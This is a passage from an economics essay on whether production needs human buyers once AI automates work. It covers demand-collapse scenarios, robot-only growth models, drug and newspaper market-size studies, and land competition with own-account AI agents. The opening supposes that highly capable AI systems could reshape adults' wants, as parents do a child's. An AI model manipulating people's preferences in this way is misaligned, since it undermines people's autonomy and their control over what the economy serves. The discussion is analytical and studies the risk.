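The essay also raises a problem that would remain even if people kept all their money. Parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants, often just by pointing out consequences or offering something new. Kulveit suggests that AI systems far more capable than people could do the same to adults. Firms might then still make exactly what people asked for, but AI systems would have shaped those requests.

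## Whether production needs human buyers at all

If AI takes over most paid work, wages disappear, and with them most of the money that people spend in shops. Some people find this reassuring because they think firms need human customers, and that an economy that stopped paying people would soon have to resume paying them or collapse. Others argue that machines could buy what other machines make, so production could continue without human customers.

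### The robots that don't buy cars

The best-known version of the first view is a joke in which Henry Ford II shows the union leader Walter Reuther around an automated factory and asks how Reuther will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars. The conversation probably didn't involve Ford. In a message that Lighter (2014) reposted in *Quote in the News*, the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole reports that Reuther did tell such a story, but about an unnamed company official in the early 1950s. The earliest evidence comes from a union conference on automation in November 1954.

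Reuther didn't expect companies to draw the right conclusion by themselves. In *Peace, Freedom, Social Justice*, a speech in Toronto, Reuther (1955) recalled that his union had fought for eleven months to get the biggest corporation in America to answer a letter. He said that whether "machines that think" were good or bad depended on what people did with them, and he wanted unions and managers to negotiate over how to share the abundance.

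He was right not to rely on companies' self-interest. Suppose a carmaker replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year with a machine that costs $30,000 a year. Even if the company loses the $2,000 a year that the worker spent on its cars, it is still at least $18,000 a year better off. Most of the worker's lost spending would have gone to other firms, which have the same reason to replace their own workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms in this position and shows that knowing about the danger to consumer demand isn't enough to make them stop.

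Robots don't buy cars, but that gives no single firm a reason to keep its workers. At most, it implies that firms as a group will regret replacing them.

### The Citrini scenario

The investment research firm Citrini Research turned this regret into a detailed story, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026). The firm published it on 22 February 2026 as a memo dated June 2028 and labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called that week's fall in the stock market possibly the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

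In the scenario, US unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent by June 2028, and the S&P 500 is 38 per cent below its October 2026 peak. The labour share, which Citrini puts at 56 per cent in 2024, drops to 46 per cent in four years.

The mechanism starts when a company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by $15 million. Its former employees spend less, so the firms that sold things to them lose revenue and try to protect their profits by replacing more of their own staff with AI.

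Finding another job doesn't help much. One character loses a $180,000-a-year job as a product manager and then earns $45,000 as an Uber driver. Others like her also become drivers, which lowers existing drivers' pay. The effect on shops is large because the lost jobs are well paid. Citrini estimates that the top tenth of earners do more than half of all US consumer spending, and that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent.

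A normal recession eventually slows the investment that caused it, but in Citrini's scenario, falling sales make firms buy more AI to cut costs. Citrini calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate through the economy because it no longer reaches households as wages.

The phrase is misleading, because all output in the national accounts is also somebody's income. The $15 million that the company saves goes to its owners, or to its customers if it lowers its prices. Output in the scenario also has plenty of buyers, but they aren't households. Chipmakers report record revenues, and the largest technology companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres. Whether total output falls depends on what the owners do with their extra income.

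The trading firm Citadel Securities made a similar objection, reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It argued that the scenario requires wages to collapse and the owners of capital to spend none of their income, whereas those owners would spend it, reinvest it or pay it in tax. Citadel also pointed out that very fast automation would make computing power more expensive, and that firms would keep human workers wherever machines cost more. That would slow the spiral but wouldn't stop it if computing power later became cheap again.

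### What it would take for output to fall

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, assumed that output falls and worked out what would have to be true for that to happen.

He starts with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 of each a day and wants no more. Self-operating nets replace the fishermen, who move to the coconut groves, and everyone may be better off because fish is cheaper. Then someone invents an automatic coconut harvester. The workers now earn nothing, so they can't buy anything. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

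Imas then puts this into a model in which firms produce only as much as people want to buy:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − fraction of extra income that people spend)

Baseline spending is what people would spend regardless of their income. It supports a larger total output because each purchase is income for someone else, who spends part of it. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60 per cent of income, the average share spent is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, which leaves 0.38 unspent. Baseline spending of $38 then supports output of 38 ÷ 0.38 = $100.

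Suppose AI reduces the workers' share to 5 per cent and prices fall by 30 per cent. The average fraction of extra income spent drops to 0.235. Lower prices raise baseline spending only slightly, to about $40, because people already have nearly everything they want. Output falls by nearly 48 per cent, to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about $52. This happens even though owners spend a fifth of their extra income, so Citadel was wrong that they would have to spend nothing.

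The result depends heavily on how much more people want when things get cheaper. If baseline spending doubled to about $77, output would stay at $100. Baseline spending of $80 would keep output at $100 even if wages disappeared.

The example also assumes that the 80 cents the owners don't spend drops out of the economy. Normally, borrowers invest what others save, and interest rates fall until there are enough borrowers. Imas therefore builds a second version that includes investment but doesn't let interest rates fall below a minimum. Before AI, firms invest 15 per cent of output. Afterwards, they would have to invest more than 50 per cent to keep output at $100. If they can't find enough worthwhile projects, output drops to about $37, and the stock of machinery shrinks by a similar proportion.

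So output falls only if the owners reach a point where they want nothing more and their savings do not become investment. In June 2026, Imas discussed this with Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, on a podcast hosted by Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell had told him that the essay was "pretty dumb" because its conditions were so implausible, and Imas had replied that showing their implausibility was the point.

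History gives some reason to doubt that wants are strictly bounded. People get enough of particular things, but then they spend their money on others. Imas gives the example of artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s without people using 40,000 times as much. Trammell imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago who expects automation to give everyone enough yurts, yogurt and horse transport, leaving them to spend all their money on singers. That economist would have missed nearly everything people have since learned to want.

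The investment condition looks even less likely in an economy with advanced AI. Patel said it would be crazy for a society to have such powerful technology and not want to build more data centres for it. Imas thinks investing more than half of output is unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects than today, but AI that could do almost any job would probably create them.

His essay also describes a slower route to decline that doesn't depend on satisfied owners. *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, models an economy in which each generation saves out of its wages and later lives on the savings. Automation makes the current owners richer, but it lowers the wages of the young, who then save less. The stock of capital shrinks, and later generations are worse off. This decline depends on young workers doing much of the saving. If wealthy owners or AI-run companies reinvested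 their profits instead, capital could keep growing while the young owned none of it.

A short-run slump is easier to imagine. People can lose their jobs within weeks, while data centres and new industries take years to build. Until then, interest rates may not fall far enough to put all the savings to use. Imas thinks weak demand could hold AI-driven growth to the lower end of current forecasts, though governments would probably act before output shrank.

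Growth also doesn't guarantee that workers share in it. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person rose but wages stagnated. Firms evidently found enough buyers without paying workers more. Imas himself warns that growth figures are a poor measure of welfare, because an economy can expand while a large part of the population loses its main source of income.

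### An economy of robots building robots

Imas's conditions don't specify who must be the buyers. A simple growth model shows that they needn't be people. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general form of this model in the 1930s.

Suppose the economy makes only one thing, an all-purpose robot. A robot lasts one period and can build 1.1 new robots in that time. If every robot builds robots, 100 of them become 110, then 121, and the economy grows by 10 per cent a period.

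An economy of firms that build robots for each other has no shortage of buyers. At $1,000 a robot, a firm that starts with 100 robots has $100,000 of equipment and ends the period with $110,000 worth. Other robot-building firms will pay $1,000 for each new robot because it will produce $1,100 worth of robots in the next period. The firms spend all their profit on more equipment. This economy has no car buyers, but it doesn't need them because no firm makes cars.

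Now let people take some of the robots for housework. A robot that spends its life cleaning kitchens builds nothing, so growth slows down. Starting with 100 robots:

| Robots that people take from every 110 built | Growth per period | Robots after 50 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | about 11,700 |
| 5 | 5% | about 1,150 |
| 10 | 0% | 100 |

Human consumption therefore slows this economy's growth, which is fastest when humans consume nothing. Von Neumann's own version includes workers, but their food counts as an input to production, much like fuel. Once robots do all the work, production no longer needs that input.

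Slower consumption isn't necessarily bad for people, however. If they take 5 of every 110 robots for their households rather than taking 10, they get half as many at first but more from the sixteenth period on. Heavy reinvestment harms them only if somebody else gets the eventual benefit, or if nobody ever consumes anything.

The same calculation is possible for a real economy, which makes thousands of goods. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an analysis revised in May 2026, supposes that free robots or AI systems replace every worker in the United States. It then uses data on 398 industries to trace what each one needs from the others, such as ore and electricity for steel, or steel and electronics for machinery. After allowing for how fast equipment wears out, it computes the "von Neumann growth rate", the fastest growth physically possible if the economy reinvests all its output and leaves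 nothing for people.

Today's economy is a long way from such a loop. Trammell pointed out on Patel's podcast that no product is yet fully automated, counting the work that went into the machines and materials used to make it. For US computers and electronics, capital receives only around 50 per cent of the value across the whole supply chain. Trammell expects some supply chains to eventually need no human work. The robot model assumes this has already happened, and it also leaves out limits on land and raw materials. Those limits would eventually stop growth, but 100 robots could still keep building 100 replacements.

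### Who would keep reinvesting

A machine-only economy requires owners who never want to consume any of what it produces. If ordinary people owned the robots, they would presumably want some services from them eventually, such as housework. AI agents acting on their own account might not, and some very rich people might not either.

Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend but would rather have it build more data centres. Trammell thinks people who never tire of accumulating capital could own most of the wealth in the long run, because they save more of their income and their savings compound. The same reasoning applies to AI-run firms, since those that reinvest the most grow the fastest.

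Imas was less sure, because if people had as much as they wanted of what capital produces, the return on building more capital would fall and rich people would have less reason to save. He noted that people have become much richer since 1820 and still spend a lot on consumption. The return in the robot economy stays at 10 per cent forever by assumption, so the model can't settle this disagreement. The answer depends largely on whether there are always new uses for more computing power.

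In *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, an essay from July 2025, Ralph Mao argues that AI's own purchases, which statisticians currently classify as business investment or intermediate goods, could replace household consumption as the driver of growth. He asks why companies facing weak consumer demand haven't invested more and sold to one another, and answers that investment stops when it no longer earns a return. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all had periods of rapid growth led by investment and government spending, but those periods all ended.

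Mao argues that returns on investment have depended on people because people turn new products into further gains. A car makes people more mobile, which helps them produce and invent more, but it doesn't make other machines more productive. If AI could invent things and put the inventions to use, investment could keep yielding returns without people. He warns that if society handles this change badly, companies may trade mainly with one another in an economy that "dwarfs the consumer market".

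The historical part of this argument is weaker than the rest. Mao offers no data showing that investment booms ended for this reason, and some inventions, such as better machine tools, directly make other machines more productive. But his basic point is consistent with the robot model. Firms invest as long as investment is profitable, and it can be profitable without a consumer buying the final product.

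Mao suggests watching for strong growth combined with high unemployment and low inflation, a falling share of household consumption in output, and profits that come increasingly from sales between businesses. An ordinary investment boom could produce the last two, so they would be weak evidence by themselves. Output figures might not reveal a problem. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that if AI systems could own property and make consumption decisions, measured world output would reflect their preferences as well as those of humans. Output could then keep rising even if people bought less every year.

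Models that begin with human wants can't show production continuing without human buyers. In McAllester's model, a loop of robots producing only for one another, and never supplying people, would have no value. But Korinek's accounting still balances when the human term is zero.

### Money that firms could do without

The demand-collapse view and the machine-only view can't both describe the long run. If machines can profitably build more machines, owners can invest their savings in them, and output needn't fall when people stop buying. If machines can't do this, a slump is possible, but so is a recovery in which firms need human customers again. People are in greater danger in the first case, even though the economy is doing well.

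Today, mass poverty would hurt company owners too. In the Citrini scenario, share prices fall by 38 per cent, and Congress starts to consider paying households a dividend from AI. Owners have a selfish reason to accept such a plan, since it would bring back their customers. In the robot economy, share prices could keep rising while people had nothing to spend, so owners would no longer have that reason, and a consumer boycott would not threaten them.

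A firm that doesn't need human customers should still serve one who pays more than it could earn otherwise. Suppose someone wants to hire a robot for its whole working life to clean a house. The robot costs $1,000 and would otherwise build $1,100 worth of new robots. The firm should turn down an offer of $1,050 but accept one of $1,150.

The minimum price also doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the economy. It is $1,100 whether there are a hundred robots or a hundred million, as long as firms can build more at the same cost. It rises if robots become better at building robots, because using one to clean a house then means giving up more new robots. However many robots there are, people can get their houses cleaned only if they can pay the minimum price.

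## Whether products for a small group of buyers still get made

A house-cleaning robot needs only one willing customer, but a firm developing a new hearing aid needs many to cover the design and tooling it pays for before the first sale. Even if people can pay what each unit costs to make, their total spending may therefore be too low for any firm to offer the product.

### The entry condition

Let *S* be what people would spend on a product in a year. Let *m* be the margin, meaning the fraction of that spending left over after the cost of making each unit, and let *F* be the fixed cost per year. The expected profit described earlier is then *m* × *S* − *F*, so a firm that sells only to people will offer the product if

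*m* × *S* ≥ *F*

Suppose people would spend $500 million a year on a new hearing aid, and the firm would have 20 per cent of that, or $100 million, left after production costs. If the fixed cost were $80 million a year, the firm would make a profit of $20 million. If the fixed cost were $120 million, the firm would lose $20 million a year, so it wouldn't make the hearing aid. Buyers would have to spend at least $400 million a year to cover the fixed cost in the first case and $600 million in the second.

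As with the shoemaker, the condition doesn't include what anyone else spends, so only the group's absolute spending matters as long as *m* and *F* stay the same.

Some products fail the condition even though they would be worth making. Suppose the hearing aid's fixed cost is $120 million and buyers would get $50 million of benefit beyond what they pay. The hearing aid would create $150 million of value after production costs, but the firm would receive only $100 million. The firm could cover the $20 million shortfall by charging more to the buyers who value the hearing aid most, if it could tell who they were.

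### Fixed costs that rise with the rest of the economy

The share of spending can still matter indirectly, because own-account agents may bid up the price of the floor space, electricity and computing power included in the fixed cost *F*. If half of the $80 million goes on these inputs and their price doubles, *F* rises to $120 million and the hearing aid is no longer made, even though its buyers have as much money as before.

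Let *Y* be total spending in the economy. Suppose one part of the fixed cost, *a*, stays the same however large the economy is, while the rest rises in proportion to *Y* and equals *b* × *Y*. The condition becomes

*m* × *S* ≥ *a* + *b* × *Y*

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives

*m* × (*S* ÷ *Y*) ≥ *a* ÷ *Y* + *b*

Here *S* ÷ *Y* is the share of all spending that goes on hearing aids. As the economy grows, *a* ÷ *Y* shrinks towards zero, so the condition comes to depend only on this share, unless *b* is zero, in which case the share never matters.

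In the earlier example, human spending doubled while total spending and the price of land both rose eighteenfold. If spending on the hearing aid also doubles, to $1 billion, the firm has $200 million to cover its fixed cost.

| Part of the original $80 million spent on inputs in fixed supply | Fixed cost after the price of those inputs rises eighteenfold | Does the firm make the hearing aid? |
|---|---|---|
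| None | $80 million | Yes |
| 5% | $148 million | Yes |
| 10% | $216 million | No |
| 50% | $760 million | No |

The break-even point is only about 9 per cent. But an eighteenfold rise is an extreme case, because it happens only if nobody can increase the supply of these inputs and the firm can't manage with less of them. After a few years, suppliers could usually provide more laboratory space or electricity, or the firm could manage with less.

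### What makes firms develop new drugs

Drugs are a good test of the entry condition because they have large fixed costs and regulators record every approval. But a good drug creates its own market, so high sales may be a result of innovation rather than its cause. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) avoids this problem by using changes in the age of the US population. As the baby boomers grew older, the market shrank for drugs that young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take, for reasons unrelated to drug innovation.

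Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories and estimated what fraction of its income each age group spent on each category. They then calculated each category's potential market over time by holding those fractions fixed while each age group's income changed as it actually did. When a potential market grew by 1 per cent, approvals of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4 per cent. Actual spending also rose by about 4 per cent, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to what people spent.

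Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) found a much weaker response in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, where 10 per cent more spending brought only 2.3 per cent more new drugs. They studied sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007, and used population, deaths and national income to isolate changes in demand. They calculated that one more drug required about $2.5 billion of extra revenue over its lifetime, or $203 million a year for 20 years. This is similar to the revenue a drug needs to break even, which is $1.6 billion to $2 billion if, as they suggest, it costs $800 million to $1 billion to develop and half of the revenue goes on production, distribution and marketing.

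Dubois and colleagues call Acemoglu and Linn's figure of 4 implausible, because it would mean that innovation gets cheaper the more of it there is. Comparing 4 with Dubois and colleagues' own estimate of 0.23 exaggerates the disagreement, since the 4 refers to potential markets. Measured against actual spending, it is about 1. The remaining difference still matters, because if spending on a disease halved, the number of new drugs for it would halve on the higher estimate but fall by only about 15 per cent on the lower one.

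Competition may explain why the response is weak. In a simple model that Dubois and colleagues describe, the number of drugs a market supports is

*N* = √(*D* × *t* ÷ 2*K*)

where *D* is the number of potential buyers, *t* is how much they mind taking a drug that doesn't quite suit them, and *K* is the fixed cost of each drug. Four times as many buyers support only twice as many drugs, because the extra rivals push prices down. By the same formula, a group that shrinks to a quarter of its size keeps half of its drugs but pays more for them. A shrinking group of buyers would therefore lose choice some time before it lost the product altogether.

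Neither study tests whether a falling share of spending does harm by itself. Both compare drug categories with one another and filter out whatever affected all categories in a given period, which would include a general rise in the cost of laboratories. The studies are good evidence that a group's own spending matters, but they don't show how much *F* would rise in an economy with many other bidders.

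Acemoglu and Linn's theoretical model does include one such effect, through the interest rate. In the model, the number of new drugs for a disease each year is

research productivity × annual profit from the leading drug − interest rate

or zero if that is negative. The annual profit depends on the income of the people who need the drug and on nobody else's. Suppose $1 billion of research produces one new drug on average and the leading drug earns $150 million a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the result is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, or one new drug every ten years. At 10 per cent, it is one every twenty years, and at 15 per cent or more research stops. If data centres returned 30 per cent a year, as in the example of the bakery's oven, research would resume only if the drug's annual profit more than doubled.

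### Diseases with few patients or poor ones

The number of people who want a product is a poor guide to whether firms will make it. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer, who argues that diseases such as malaria get too little research because the people who suffer from them can't pay much. Gout is a milder example. Dubois and colleagues quote a 2009 newspaper report that two to six million Americans had gout, yet sales of gout medicines were only $53.4 million a year. Regulators at the time had just approved the first new gout drug in more than 40 years, and most patients took a generic pill that cost 10 to 50 cents. Firms became interested when the number of patients rose and it seemed likely that patients or their insurers would pay several dollars a day for something better.

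Governments can also make small markets more profitable to serve. US law classifies a drug as an "orphan" if it treats a condition that affects fewer than 200,000 people. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers firms incentives to develop such drugs, including a tax credit for clinical trials, which lowers *F*, and a period of protection from competitors, which raises *m*. In the hearing-aid example, a subsidy of a quarter of the $120 million fixed cost would reduce it to $90 million and make the product viable again.

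The inducements seem to have worked. Acemoglu and Linn report that Frank Lichtenberg and Joel Waldfogel found that mortality fell among people with rare diseases, relative to other people, after the Act took effect. They also describe a study by Amy Finkelstein in which policies that made vaccines more profitable led to more clinical trials of vaccines.

Similar subsidies could keep products for people available in an economy where machines did most of the spending, but someone would have to fund them. Taxpayers who fund orphan drugs know that they or their children could develop a rare disease. Own-account agents would have no such reason to contribute, so the money would have to come from people, or from a government that could still tax the agents.

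Patients with rare diseases also benefit from spending by everyone else. They use the same hospitals as other people, and the firms that make their drugs hire chemists whose training was partly funded by sales of other drugs. Sales of a drug for a rare disease therefore have to cover only the costs specific to that drug. If machines did most of the spending, people would lose most of the benefit they get from sharing costs with other buyers.

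Shared costs can turn a small loss into a large one. Suppose ten drugs each bring in $100 million a year after production costs and each have $75 million a year in fixed costs of their own. All ten also rely on a testing laboratory that costs $200 million a year. Split equally, the laboratory costs $20 million per drug, which leaves a profit of $5 million on each. If three of the drugs fail, the laboratory costs almost $29 million for each of the other seven. That is more than the $25 million each has left after its own fixed costs, so the laboratory closes. People would lose all ten drugs, though only three were in trouble at first. The optimists' argument still holds in this example, because the laboratory stays open as long as people's absolute spending doesn't fall and costs don't rise. But the margin for error is smaller than a calculation for one product at a time suggests.

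### One newspaper for two groups of readers

A shop can sell both tea and coffee, but some products can exist in only one version, such as the front page of a town's only daily newspaper. In those cases, the larger group of buyers usually gets the version it prefers, so each group's share of spending matters directly.

Suppose a town's newspaper has a fixed cost of $10 million a year. After printing costs, one group of readers would bring in $9 million and another would bring in $5 million. Together they can support one paper, and the editor has good reason to fill it with what the larger group likes. If the town doubles, the smaller group brings in $10 million and can support its own paper, although it is still the same fraction of the town.

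Growth doesn't help a small group of buyers when everybody has to use the same version. A road, for example, has one set of traffic rules. If own-account agents paid for most of the traffic and wanted freight to move without stopping, pedestrians could lose their crossings even if they spent more than ever.

Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, examined 246 US radio markets and found that larger markets had more variety. The title refers to the benefit people get from living near others who share their tastes, because together they can support a product that none of them could support alone. Places with more Black residents had more stations aimed at Black listeners, and a larger share of Black people listened to the radio. Having more white residents did not increase the number of these stations and may have reduced it.

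George and Waldfogel (2003), in *Who Affects Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?*, found a similar pattern in print. Black people were more likely to buy a daily paper in markets with larger Black populations, and white people in markets with larger white populations. The same was true of Hispanic and non-Hispanic readers. The study gives evidence that this was because of what the papers covered. It found no such pattern by education, income or age.

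These results favour the optimists more than they might seem to. Black radio listeners were affected most by how many of them there were. Growth in the white population did them little or no harm, which is roughly what the entry condition implies.

The comparison with AI agents is less straightforward, because these groups of readers and listeners want much the same things from most products, whereas own-account agents might have almost nothing in common with people. That would be worse for people in some markets and better in others. An agent that never reads a newspaper gives the editor no reason to change the front page, but it also doesn't help pay for the paper. People have most to fear where they and the agents need the same thing but want different versions of it, as with roads, ports or the software that shops use to take orders.

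### When firms follow richer customers

If firms develop new products for whoever's spending is growing fastest, people could fall behind without losing anything they already have. Jaravel (2019), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, found signs of this in American shops between 2004 and 2015. Prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth of households than for the richest fifth, which adds up to more than 7 per cent over the period. The gap was about 0.88 points when the calculation included the value of new products, and 0.37 points for everything households buy, including housing and health care.

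Jaravel used records from about 50,000 households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases. He argues that as richer households' demand grew, firms brought out more products for them, and competition from the new products pushed down the prices of existing ones. To check that demand was the cause, he used changes in the size of age, education, racial and regional groups, which buy different things. When demand for a type of product grew 1 percentage point faster, inflation for existing products of that type was 0.42 points lower. He estimates that this process accounts for more than half of the inflation gap between rich and poor households.

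His best example is organic food, whose sales grew by 11.2 per cent a year, compared with 2.8 per cent for all food. Organic spinach cost 60 per cent more than ordinary spinach in 2004, but only 7 per cent more by 2015. Cheaper organic food held down the official index of food prices, which held down increases in food stamps, even though most people on food stamps don't buy organic food. A future basic income could shrink in the same way if governments tied it to a price index that included what machines buy.

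Jaravel also found that growing demand had this effect, but high, stagnant demand did not. So a large human market that had stopped growing might keep its existing products and get few new ones. However, his results compare rich and poor households, and don't show that poorer households had fewer products because richer ones spent more.

Estimates of rich households' share of American consumer spending vary widely. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reported a Moody's Analytics estimate that the top tenth by income accounted for 49.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Moody's more recent figure is lower, at more than 45 per cent, according to Horwich (2026) in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, a review for the Minneapolis Fed. The difference is probably due partly to an adjustment for taxes that Moody's adopted after the earlier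 estimate (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Horwich also reports that the government's household survey put the top tenth's share at 23 per cent in 2024. A prototype that scales the survey up to match the national accounts gives 25.7 per cent for 2023, slightly less than in 2000.

Surveys miss many of the very rich, while Moody's doesn't observe spending but infers it by subtracting estimated savings from income. Hoham and Yang's *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility* followed Moody's method but allowed for taxes. It found that the top fifth of earners did 57 per cent of spending between 2020 and mid-2025, up from 53 per cent in the 1990s. The top tenth's true share of spending is probably between a quarter and just under a half, and it may not have changed much.

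Even the Moody's figures are partly reassuring. They imply that the bottom 60 per cent of households do only 23 per cent of the spending, yet supermarkets stock plenty for them to buy. Those households spend trillions of dollars a year, enough to cover the fixed costs of many products.

There is some evidence that firms have shifted towards the rich. Horwich mentions, as anecdotes, retailers that describe a split customer base, and airlines and hotels that promote the growth of their premium fares and luxury brands. Jaravel cites more systematic evidence. A study by Benjamin Faber and Thibault Fally found that the most productive firms target wealthier households, and one by Alon Eizenberg found that rapid progress in computer processors mostly benefited the fifth of consumers who cared least about price.

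Poorer households benefit from rich households' spending, because many products that firms first made for the rich, such as cars, later became cheap enough for almost everyone, and organic spinach now costs only a little more than the ordinary kind. People might not benefit from AI agents' spending in the same way, because this works only for products that both groups want. Spending by own-account agents on server coolant, for example, would not produce better hearing aids.

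### If AI makes small markets cheaper to serve

All of this evidence comes from a world in which people designed the products, and AI could make design much cheaper. Suppose that $60 million of the hearing aid's original $80 million fixed cost goes on design and planning, and $20 million on the factory. If AI cuts the cost of design and planning by 90 per cent, the fixed cost falls to $26 million, and buyers need to spend only $130 million a year to get the product, instead of $400 million. Even if competing bids for inputs tripled the cost of the factory, the fixed cost would be $66 million and the necessary spending $330 million, so people would still be better served than before.

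The effect should be largest for products that consist mainly of information. A newspaper has one front page because it used to be expensive to write another. Software could write a different edition for each reader, so a small group would no longer depend on an editor who had the majority in mind. A person or system would still have to find out what happened at the council meeting, and cheaper writing doesn't reduce that cost. In 1999, Waldfogel expected satellites and the internet to help people whose tastes differed from their neighbours' by connecting them into larger markets. Delegated agents could also help by translating between people and systems built for machines. For example, someone whose agent did the ordering could still buy from a shop that took orders only from software.

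The cost of developing drugs is harder to reduce. The development costs that Dubois and colleagues cite include clinical trials, failed drugs and the cost of capital. AI might reduce failures by choosing better candidates, but a trial still needs patients, who are scarce for rare diseases, and it takes time to see whether they recover.

Firms may also spend some of what they save on trying to outdo one another. Dubois and colleagues point out that drug companies choose how much to invest and take on larger projects when they expect larger profits. This competition could raise fixed costs again, though probably less in small markets, where potential profits are smaller.

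Cheap design also depends on computing power, which own-account agents would want more than almost anything else. If AI came to need only a tenth as much computing to design a hearing aid while the price of computing tripled, the design would still cost 70 per cent less than before. It would be much harder to cut the cost of factories, land and clinical trials by that much.

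## When humans and machines compete for scarce resources

AI can make it cheaper to design a factory, but it can't create more land to build it on. When own-account agents spend more, manufacturers can make more shoes, but landowners can only charge more. So how much people get of a reproducible good, such as shoes, depends on how much they spend, while how much they get of an irreproducible factor, such as land, depends on their share of total spending on it.

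As explained earlier, extra buyers don't necessarily raise the price of shoes. But the price of land rises until buyers want no more land than exists, and each group's share of the land equals its share of the money spent on land.

### Ten times the goods and a tenth of the land

Suppose total spending rises from 100 to 10,000 while human spending rises from 90 to 900. If manufactured goods cost the same, people can buy ten times as many. But if every buyer, human or machine, spends 20 per cent of their money on land, total spending on land rises from 20 to 2,000, and land becomes a hundred times as expensive. People spend ten times as much on land but get a tenth as much of it, so their share falls from 90 per cent to 9 per cent.

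Whether they are better off depends on how much land matters to them. Economists often assume Cobb-Douglas preferences, which means that people spend a fixed fraction of their money on each good, whatever it costs. If that fraction is 20 per cent for land, and ^ means "to the power of", then

welfare = goods^0.8 × land^0.2

With ten times the goods and a tenth of the land, people are as well off as if they had about four times as much of both (10^0.8 × 0.1^0.2 = 10^0.6 ≈ 4). If they spent half their money on land, the gain and the loss would cancel out, and if they spent more than half, they would be worse off.

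In this formula, more goods can make up for lost land, however little land people have left. But people need somewhere to sleep and somewhere to grow food. A more realistic formula includes a minimum amount of land that people need and counts only the land beyond it towards their welfare. Land still becomes a hundred times as expensive while people have only ten times as much money, so the minimum takes up ten times as large a share of their budget.

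| Minimum need, as a share of all land | Part of human spending it takes before | Part it takes after | Human welfare after, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 4.0 times |
| 10% | 2% | 24% | 3.1 times |
| 20% | 5% | 53% | 2.0 times |
| 30% | 9% | 88% | 0.5 times |
| 35% | 11% | 108% | People can't meet the need |

People have ten times as much to spend in the new economy, but they can no longer afford to meet a need that took 11 per cent of their money in the old one. The same calculation applies to energy if its supply can't grow. The table understates the danger to poor people, who would run short first, because it counts humanity as a single buyer.

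Land also varies in quality. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) describes a city where rich property owners take the homes near the centre and workers move to the edge, where their commutes are longer. Those workers can be worse off even if their wages buy as many manufactured goods as before.

As before, the result also depends on how much land machines want and on who collects the rent. If machines spent only 2 per cent of their money on land, people would keep about half of the land. In the example, landowners receive 2,000 in rent, while people spend only 900 on everything. If people still owned 90 per cent of the land, they would collect 1,800 in rent. So unless they are saving most of their income, they must already have lost more than half of the land.

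Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, derives a formula for the effect of ownership. Applied to this example, it is

share of land used = 0.8 × share of other income + 0.2 × share of land owned

If people owned 90 per cent of the land and received 1 per cent of all other income, they could afford to use almost 19 per cent of the land. If they owned no land, they could afford to use less than 1 per cent of it.

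Song also shows that automation doesn't always raise rents. When computing gets cheaper, buyers may buy so much more of it that their total spending on it rises, which leaves less to bid for land. But the model holds the economy's basic resources constant, so it doesn't rule out the hundredfold price rise in the example, which comes from a hundredfold rise in spending.

### Korinek's model

The two-good example takes both the spending shares and the ownership of land as given. Korinek's model, which he presented in several talks in 2018 and 2019, explains how they change. It builds on the accounting described earlier, in which humans and machines together absorb all output, so markets clear. Each type also supplies labour. Its numbers grow if it absorbs more than it needs to maintain them and shrink if it absorbs less. Output depends on human labour, machine labour and *T*, a factor in fixed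 supply such as land or energy.

The absorption frontier is the set of combinations of human and machine numbers that such an economy can sustain indefinitely. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works it out for a simple case:

output = *T*^*a* × (human labour + machine labour)^(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the fraction of output that goes to the owners of *T*. If *T* is 1 and *a* is one half, output is the square root of total labour. Suppose each person supplies 1 unit of labour and needs 0.1 units of output. Without machines, the economy sustains 100 people, who produce 10 units of output and need all of it.

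If we add machines that also supply 1 unit of labour and need 0.1 units of upkeep, fifty people and fifty machines still produce 10 units. These low-productivity machines therefore compete with humans, and each one takes the place of one person.

Machines that need only 0.025 units of upkeep can increase the number of people the economy sustains, but only if people own enough of the land:

| Who owns the land | Output | People sustained |
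|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines in the economy | 10 | 100 |
| People | 20 | 133 |
| People and machines, half each | 31 | 93 |
| Machines | 40 | 0 |

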